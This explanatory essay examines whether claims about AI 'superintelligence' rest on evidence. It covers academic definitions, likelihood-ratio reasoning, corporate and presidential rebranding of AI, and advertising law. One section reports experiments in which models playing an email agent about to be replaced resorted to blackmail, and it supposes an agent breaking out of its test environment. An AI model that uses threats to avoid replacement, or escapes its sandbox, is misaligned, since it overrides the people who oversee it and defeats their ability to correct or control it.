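# Does the word "superintelligence" rest on evidence? What trends in AI capability can and cannot establish

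## What "superintelligence" means and the four claims made with it

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The word could apply to an enhanced human brain, but nearly everyone who uses it today means artificial intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual academic meaning in a 1998 paper and a 2014 book. Companies and investors have since applied it to AI systems that are already on sale, that are under construction, or that may never exist. In September 2026 President Donald Trump relabeled artificial intelligence as a whole "Super intelligence", as Croxton reported in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

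Arguments about the word "superintelligence" often use a few other terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, and researchers have not agreed on a test for AGI. Narrow performance means success on one task or in one field, regardless of what the system can do elsewhere. General capability means competence across many fields, including on tasks nobody prepared the system for.

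### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic form of that argument.

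Good seems to have thought that going from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one would be a fairly short step. He judged it fairly probable that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, twice the money would be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

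*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether it is a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. Both can do things that no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

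The 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, words the definition a little differently. There, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes this definition and comments that "virtually all domains" is the important part. The definition no longer mentions the best human brains, so readers have to decide which humans Bostrom meant. Most people assume he meant the best ones, as in the 1998 paper.

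The book also divides superintelligence into three forms. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. The 1998 paper already outlined this division, using "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with roughly human abilities and much greater speed. A later postscript reserved "strong superintelligence" for one that is also functionally superior.

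Which form a speaker has in mind matters in practice. Speed superintelligence follows almost automatically once human-level AI exists, because hardware improves. In Bostrom's example, a processor twice as fast gives a machine that thinks twice as fast, with no advance in software. The collective form is harder to judge. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book's chapter on the three forms, takes the retail chain Target as a case. An employee at the door can stop a theft of chewing gum about as quickly as the gum's owner could, but the company did its thinking earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put somebody at the door, and this may have taken months or years. A firm can be cleverer than any of its members at slow problems and no cleverer at fast ones. Similarly, knowing that a thousand copies of an AI model are working together is not enough to establish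 how well the group performs across many domains.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The definitions so far describe an endpoint but not the levels of ability below it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to define those levels in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches that standard.

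| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None in 2023 |
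| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence; none in 2023 |

The entries for language models describe products from September 2023, which newer ones have long since surpassed. The rows and columns, and the rules for using them, are less dated.

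Above the lowest level, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared with that of people who can write English. A general rating depends on the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They consider it enough for a system to demonstrate an ability, even if nobody puts the system to use.

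Under the framework that Morris and colleagues propose, a critic can show that a system has not reached a given level of AGI just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. To qualify for the level, a system must pass most of a broad test, including new tasks that the testers add as they go. Morris and colleagues did not write that test, and they declined to set the share of tasks a system would have to pass, although they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100 percent. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, says the field still lacks empirical grounding for claims about AGI, and proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for measuring progress. If there is no agreed test for AGI, there cannot be one for superintelligence, which is a higher bar.

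### Where the definitions part company

An AI system might prove theorems better than any living mathematician but be unable to learn a new job over a month, as an ordinary recruit can. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on whom it must outperform, in how many fields, and by how much.

In mathematics, the system far outperforms the median person, but this is a weak standard, since a pocket calculator does the same at multiplication. The system also outperforms the best expert. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard, writing of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Outperforming individual mathematicians doesn't meet that standard, because mathematicians also work together, and for decades. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers on a collective standard. Its artificial superintelligence (ASI)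 reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with better tools they might first build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no machine could ever count as ahead of them.

Quite different machines fit between these standards. A system that matched but did not surpass the leading expert in every field would have no human equal, since nobody is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI (a median human on most cognitive tasks) and their ASI. Morris and colleagues would rate it no higher than "Exceptional" on their grid, because it would not outperform the best humans.

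The theorem-prover is too narrow to count as a superintelligence under these definitions. Good required a system to surpass humans in all intellectual activities and Bostrom in practically every field, while Genewein and colleagues exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain. On the grid, the theorem-prover is a superhuman narrow AI, in the same cell as AlphaFold.

The case gets harder if the company's system also surpasses the best practitioners in law, medicine, programming and so on, but still cannot learn a job. Most work depends on learning over weeks. An engineer who retained nothing from her first month on a project would be a poor engineer in the second, whatever her exam results. Counting subjects might suggest that the system covers "virtually all domains", but that would treat this kind of learning as just one more subject. The grid explicitly includes the acquisition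 of new skills in generality, and Bostrom seems to agree that it is important. In remarks to Business Insider, reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared current AI to a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

The required margin is the vaguest part. Good wrote "far surpass", Bostrom "greatly exceeds", and Chalmers, in a later reply to his critics, "far greater than human levels", but none gives a figure. The grid has no margin, so a system that beat the best human at every task only slightly would qualify for the top cell. A margin in mathematics could also mean either proving in an hour what takes the best mathematician a year or proving what no mathematician ever would. Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality applies here too, since a machine might do one without the other.

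Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, argue in remarks also quoted by The Week that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They say AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a reason not to describe a machine as "twice as intelligent" as a person. The objection is weaker against definitions that require breadth, because one can check whether people still do better in any large area without ranking anybody on a single scale. However, those definitions could exclude a machine with very deep but very uneven abilities, even if it transformed whole industries.

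### Four claims and the evidence for each

Factual statements about superintelligence usually make one of four claims: that it exists now, that present systems are trending toward it, that it will arrive by a given date, or that it is possible in principle. A person can reject some of these claims and accept others, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He finds it laughable that AI has already reached the level Good described, and he does not expect it to do so this decade, but he grants that superintelligence may come someday.

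How strongly an observation supports a claim depends on how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The theorem-prover can illustrate it with invented probabilities. A superintelligent system would almost certainly beat every mathematician, with probability 0.99, but a system merely built for mathematics might also do so, with probability 0.5. The ratio is about 2, so the victory should only double the odds that the system is superintelligent, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 when expressed as a ratio of "for" to "against". If a superintelligence would fail to learn a job with probability 0.01 and any other system would fail with probability 0.9, that failure divides the odds by 90.

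Anyone who claims that superintelligence exists now should be able to name the system. The claim would be supported if that system outperformed the best humans in many fields, on tasks that outsiders chose and the developer had not seen, including tasks that take a long time, such as learning a job. If the system lacks even one broad ability that ordinary people have, that counts heavily against the claim.

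Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the present tense on a podcast on July 25, 2026, when he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". "Singularity" is a related term that usually refers to a point where AI improves itself faster than people can keep up. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that AI cannot yet learn as it operates or make itself smarter. Marcus answered with a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, taken from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do at most two. That figure deserves some caution because Marcus is a party to the bet, but even if he was wrong about several items, large gaps would still have remained that summer.

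The claim that there is a trend toward superintelligence is about the direction of change, so one impressive system cannot establish it. The claim needs repeated measurements over time of something that tracks general capability, and a reason to think the improvement will continue past human level. A plateau or rapid gains in a few fields while other abilities stood still would count against it. If successive versions of the theorem-prover went from undergraduate level to world champion in three years but got no better at learning a job, they would show a trend in theorem-proving, not a trend toward superintelligence.

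Forecasting a date requires all of this plus a rate of progress, a definite threshold, and an explanation of how the measured quantity produces intelligence. It also helps if earlier forecasts by the same method were accurate. Missed milestones count against a forecast before its date arrives, but a forecast that names no threshold can hardly be proved wrong. Good's forecast for the twentieth century did not come true, but he had said only "more probable than not", and one miss does not refute a probability.

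Bostrom's 1998 paper is more instructive because it shows his calculations. He multiplied the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get an upper estimate of roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for a human-level machine. His lower estimate, 10<sup>14</sup>, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina. Computer speeds were doubling every twelve to eighteen months, and at that rate the fastest supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

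Bostrom read the trend in processor speed correctly, and the hardware arrived on time. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. In a postscript that month, he noted that hardware had passed the lower estimate but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have come with it. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50 percent. The trend in processor speed could not show how long the software would take, for which he had offered what he called a wild guess of about fifteen years of neuroscience.

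The claim that superintelligence is possible in principle is the easiest of the four to defend. Its support comes from physics and computer science, and benchmark scores hardly bear on it. Human brains show that matter can think at the human level, and there is no obvious reason why that level should be a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can speed up a digital mind, copy it exactly and give it more memory, none of which they can do with a brain. They think it unlikely that AI would stall near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. A physical or mathematical limit close to the human level would count against the claim. The limits they describe for any intelligent system rule out omniscience but leave plenty of room above the best human. Someone can accept all this and still think that superintelligence is a century away, because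 the claim is only about whether it is possible.

"We aim to build superintelligence" differs from the four claims because it states a goal, which a company can have without any evidence about AI capability. The company's budget, hiring and the work its researchers do can show whether it is sincere, but benchmark scores can't, because people can sincerely pursue a goal they will never reach.

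## What company and government use of the word proves

Academics had used the word "superintelligence" for about 25 years before companies took it up in earnest. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*, about "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". This loose description was close to the academic meaning, and it referred to machines that OpenAI did not have. Companies have since used the word for a start-up, two corporate departments and a line of revenue, and the US government has used it for everything it previously called AI.

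### Company names and sales language

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with two partners in June 2024. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company planned to sell nothing until it reached that goal, so its name stated an aim and could hardly mislead customers. Investors, who did have to judge that aim, put in $1 billion within three months, although the launch statement did not define superintelligence or explain how to recognize it.

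In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered the company's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he published a letter about "personal superintelligence", which he described by its benefits, such as helping people reach their goals, create things and be better friends. These benefits don't specify a level of performance, and much simpler software could claim to offer some of them. Zuckerberg also claimed that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, but he gave no measurements.

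Zuckerberg later went further, telling investors on an earnings call that Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people", according to South (2026) in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*. In the autumn of 2026 he tied the promise to an AI agent called Muse. "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone," he said, in the same week that Meta priced $25 billion of common stock as part of a plan to raise nearly $100 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. Zuckerberg's phrase is mostly about distribution, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns what an intellect can do, regardless of how many people can use it.

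Microsoft came closer to a definition. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team that would work toward "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". One of his examples was medical diagnosis. Outsiders could test a diagnostic system against doctors, but they have no comparable test for "personal superintelligence". However, Suleyman's version leaves out breadth, since a program that diagnosed better than every doctor would still be a narrow system. Microsoft could therefore truthfully announce a "medical superintelligence" by its own definition without having built what Bostrom meant by the word.

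Whether a company uses the word is a poor guide to how much it is claiming. Altman has made the boldest claims about timing. He wrote in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started", and said on a podcast in July 2026 that the world was already "in the singularity". Both times, he named no system that met a definition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoided the fashionable terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote instead of "powerful AI", which he defined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. This is a much larger claim than Zuckerberg's, and easier to check.

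The vocabulary changed again on the earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI", according to a CNBC report summarized in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) notes that Musk used the abbreviation "SI" on Tesla's October 21 call. He has also said that his AI company SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

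SpaceX now has a business segment called Super Intelligence. It took in $7.6 billion in the quarter, more than the satellite internet service Starlink, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. The segment runs the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity, so rent from data centers counts as Super Intelligence revenue. The revenue would be the same if the segment had another name, so it isn't evidence of superintelligence.

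At a White House event, Musk began to say "AI" and corrected himself to "SI", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). People make this kind of correction when they have learned a new name for something they already know.

### Executive Order 14434

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that little would change for them immediately. The order does not alter any statute, impose obligations on private parties, or include penalties.

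It also keeps the old definition. In the full text, which Hindustan Times printed, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in *15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)*. That provision covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. A spam filter would seem to qualify, as would film recommendation software. The definition doesn't require any minimum level of performance, let alone a superhuman one, so an agency that changes a system's label from AI to SI makes no new claim about what the system can do.

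The order makes claims about capability only in its preamble, where Trump says that today's systems let Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field, and that they "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Even if the first claim is true, it describes what people can do with a tool, and telescopes also let astronomers do what was previously impossible. The preamble cites no evidence, and one of its historical claims is doubtful. Trump writes that the technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, but the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, already aimed at machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

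Hindustan Times attributes the renaming to the technology's bad reputation, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community. A new name might help with that, but "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton pointed out a week before the order. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by two progressive members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, to ban one type of AI, superintelligence. Under the executive branch's new usage, their proposal would seem to ban even spam filters.

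Other official titles are similarly ambiguous, and they are not evidence of what any system can do. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order, but Arnold & Porter say it contains voluntary controls and audits for frontier models, which already exist. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

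The label could still gain a more definite meaning. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities in the preamble. If the proposal set a threshold that some systems would fail, calling a system super intelligent would be a claim about what it can do. However, only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. No public version seems to have appeared by the end of November.

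On the day of that deadline, Trump posted that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. He was annoyed that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial" instead of "super intelligence". The SEC, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, had already adopted the phrase. Earlier in November, Atkins closed a roundtable on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026).

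An agency can use a phrase without requiring others to use it. The SEC had issued no proposed rule or public statement when the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar covered the announcement in *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*. According to The Straits Times, SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings use other terms. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

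### The marketing argument

Several critics argue that "superintelligence" has always been a sales device. Their argument has four premises, which come from different critics.

One premise is that the word has no fixed meaning, so nobody who uses it can be shown to be wrong. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this about "AI" itself, which they regard as a marketing term that groups unrelated technologies together and makes them all seem more capable than they are. SpaceX's revenue segment and the executive order fit this description well. The academic concept fits it less well, because it requires breadth, which clearly excludes a chess computer. The argument only requires the premise to be true of how companies talk, and it is.

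The critics also point out that the people who use the word gain from it. Meta, for example, raised the low end of its planned 2026 capital spending from $130 billion to $135 billion in its third-quarter report, with the high end at $145 billion. It also announced a new class of nonvoting shares that it could use to raise money and buy companies, as NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market* (2026) reported. A chief executive asking investors for that much patience benefits if they expect something historic. James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities scholar, adds a political benefit in his Noema essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025). If the public believes that a godlike machine is coming, the few companies that might build it look like the natural authorities on how to govern it, and complaints about their current conduct look petty. This benefit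 is harder to measure than a stock offering, but the incentive is clear.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that companies would use the word whether or not it was true. Nobody can observe what Zuckerberg would have said if Muse had been weaker. But the switch from "AI" to "SI" after September 29 is fairly direct evidence for the premise, because it followed a presidential order and no one tied it to a change in any product.

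The last premise is that the systems fall short when somebody checks. Marcus supports this with his ten-item list, most of which he thought current systems would fail. Bender and Hanna go further and deny that language models understand anything. That claim is much more contested, but the argument does not depend on it, because a system that cannot do a job falls short whether or not it understands anything.

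If the first three premises are right, outsiders learn very little from a company's use of the word, but the company's claim may still be true. Drug manufacturers profit from saying that their drugs work and would like to say so whether or not they do, yet they are sometimes right. To show that a claim is false, critics have to examine the systems, as Marcus does. His list is relevant to whether superintelligence exists now, but much less so to whether it will exist in 2035. The critics have interests too. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and Marcus has a reputation and a bet that depend on slow progress.

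### How far a statement should move belief

A numerical example shows how incentives can weaken an announcement as evidence. Suppose a company announces that its new model outperforms leading specialists in most professions, and an outsider had given this a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and, because it has shares to sell, with probability 0.8 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the outsider's prior odds of 0.25 (one to four) by this ratio gives 0.281, so the announcement raises the probability from 20 to 22 percent.

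Now suppose that independent testers give the model new tasks from many professions. The test is hard, so the model would pass with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. A pass is therefore six times as likely if the claim is true, and it should raise the outsider's odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. The probabilities are all invented, but they make it possible to compare different kinds of evidence from the same starting point.

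| What the outsider observes | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| The company does not make it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% |
| The model passes the independent test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |
| The model fails the test | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 10% |
| An agency uses the word because it must | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

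In this example, a company's silence is more informative than an announcement would be. If nearly every company would boast, the outsider should wonder why one doesn't. It would be rash to draw the same inference about Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet just because their chief executives kept saying "AI". They declined a political label, which is different from declining to make a claim about their models.

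Repetition does not help much either. It would take sixteen announcements, each independent of the others and with a ratio of 1.125, to outweigh the one independent test. Zuckerberg's and Musk's announcements are not independent, since both men face similar investors and the same president. On October 8 Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" rather than "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". A chief executive who wants federal contracts now has a reason to say "super intelligence" that has nothing to do with computers, which pushes the ratio even closer to 1.

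### Replies to the marketing argument

The idea of superintelligence is older than the products, as defenders of the word often point out. Good and Bostrom wrote about it with no chatbot to promote, so companies did not invent the concept to raise money. But this history does little to justify a company's use of the word today. People used "natural" honestly for centuries before food companies printed it on boxes, and the companies wanted the word for its good reputation. The history may even help the critics, because a company can borrow an academic term and drop the demanding part of its definition, as Microsoft did with the requirement of breadth.

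A better reply is that many people who warn about superintelligence have nothing to sell. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. These people would be less likely than a chief executive to give a warning they thought was false, so their warnings deserve a higher likelihood ratio than 1.125. How much higher depends on how good their reasons are, since sincere people can be wrong, and on whether they reached their views independently or from the same benchmark results.

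Bender and Hanna answer that those who fear AI and those who sell it both assume the technology is about to become overwhelmingly powerful, and that fear is good advertising. They may be right that fear helps sell AI. Still, a warning can be true even if it helps Meta's share price, and Hinton is not selling AI just because the people who sell it find him useful. The more serious limit is that most of the people giving these warnings think superintelligence may arrive and would be dangerous, and someone can take that very seriously without believing that Muse is a superintelligence.

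Defenders also point to things AI companies do against their own commercial interests. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which its own model Claude, and models from other developers, played a company's email agent that was about to be replaced. In many runs the models resorted to blackmail. A business that sells AI agents would presumably have preferred a different result. Laboratories have also paused training and held back releases, which delays their work and reduces their revenue. Statements and actions that hurt a company are better evidence than ones that help it, because the company has less reason to produce them without a real basis.

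This reply is right about costs, but it tends to use the evidence to support the wrong claim. If a laboratory stops work because an agent broke out of its test environment, that is evidence that the agent is good at escaping, which is a narrow ability. The blackmail experiments tested how models behave under pressure and did not compare their abilities with anyone's. One could accept all these findings and still conclude that present systems are dangerous, unreliable and well short of superintelligence.

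Restraint can also benefit a company. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company lost little by the delay, since it was not selling GPT-2, and gained a great deal of attention. Halting an expensive training run for weeks while competitors carry on is a much stronger signal of concern, because the strength of the signal depends on the company's loss minus whatever it gained in publicity.

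Meta's capital budget of up to $145 billion in a year is good evidence that the company expects AI to be very useful, a belief shared by many people who think superintelligence is far off. The budget doesn't show that "superintelligence" is more than a slogan, because the spending could pay off without any superintelligence. Meta's revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion in the third quarter, and Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used Muse in its first six weeks. A company with those figures has ordinary commercial reasons to buy computers.

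### What the law asks of advertisers and companies

US consumer law has a rule for sellers who would make the same claim whether or not it was true. Since its *Pfizer* decision of 1972, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. An advertiser who says "tests prove" must have the tests. The rule concerns the evidence an advertiser had when making the claim, so one who guessed correctly has still broken it.

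The FTC has challenged AI companies for advertising claims they lacked evidence to support. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In tests on general-purpose text, the detector was 53 percent accurate. DoNotPay's claim comes closest to a claim of superintelligence because it compared a chatbot with skilled humans, but it covered only one profession and claimed only to match them.

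Meta's statement "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone" would be much harder to prosecute. The FTC does not generally pursue puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable customer takes it as a statement of fact. "Superintelligence" is vague enough to protect a company that uses it, and the same vagueness makes the word nearly worthless as evidence. If Meta advertised that Muse gave better legal advice than leading attorneys, it would need to have evidence before making the claim.

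The SEC polices what companies tell investors, and it has pursued several for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its algorithms used client data in ways they did not, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers completed them by hand.

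These disputes were about facts an investigator could look up, such as what data an algorithm used or who filled in an order form. Promises about the future are legally safer. When shareholders sue, a 1995 statute protects many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful cautionary language, so a company that includes such language can say "we aim to build superintelligence" with little legal risk. The White House accord may be more binding than its voluntary status suggests, because its signatories made specific promises, such as an independent external audit. Arnold & Porter warn that the SEC could act against a public company if its departure from that commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation.

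Tom's Guide suggests readers ask what a company measured, who evaluated the system, and whether the results hold outside the conditions chosen for the demonstration. Investors could ask the same about a filing, but if the term were compulsory, they would find it harder to tell which filings to question. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. Presto had claimed that its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, although the vast majority of orders still required human help. If the SEC makes "super intelligence" mandatory and keeps the statutory definition, a company with a similar product would have to tell shareholders it is super intelligence.

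## Beating the best humans at one task and surpassing them in general

Outsiders can check a machine's win over a world champion, unlike a company's choice of words. AI systems have been beating world champions since the 1990s, and each time people have had to decide what the result implied about untested tasks.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It evaluated 200 million positions a second using chess knowledge that its programmers had built in, as the mathematician Steven Strogatz recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022). None of this was useful outside chess, so Deep Blue could not have played checkers or discussed the match.

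Deep Blue showed that a machine with no other abilities could beat the chess champion, so its victory was almost no evidence of general intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. This was a reasonable guess when every chess champion had been a person. He assumed that a machine without general intelligence would almost never beat the champion, which would have given a victory a very high likelihood ratio.

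AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Go has far too many positions for Deep Blue's style of search, so DeepMind trained neural networks, first on human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The learning method was quite general. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that learned Go could not play chess.

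A superhuman program can have a serious weakness even within the one game it plays. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring KataGo into misjudging stones that formed a ring. One of the researchers, himself an amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15.

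It is less clear which humans AlphaFold beat. In a 2020 contest, its second version predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. No biologist could do this by reading a protein's chemical sequence, so the useful comparison is with laboratory methods rather than unaided people. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which suggests that a narrow system can still be very important.

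### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a harder case because several of this year's results came from Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software and drafts letters. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, and that several independent mathematicians verified the result.

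In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The institute's rules accept either a proof that this never happens or an example where it does. The example may include a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's agents used one. According to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*, the company said about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours.

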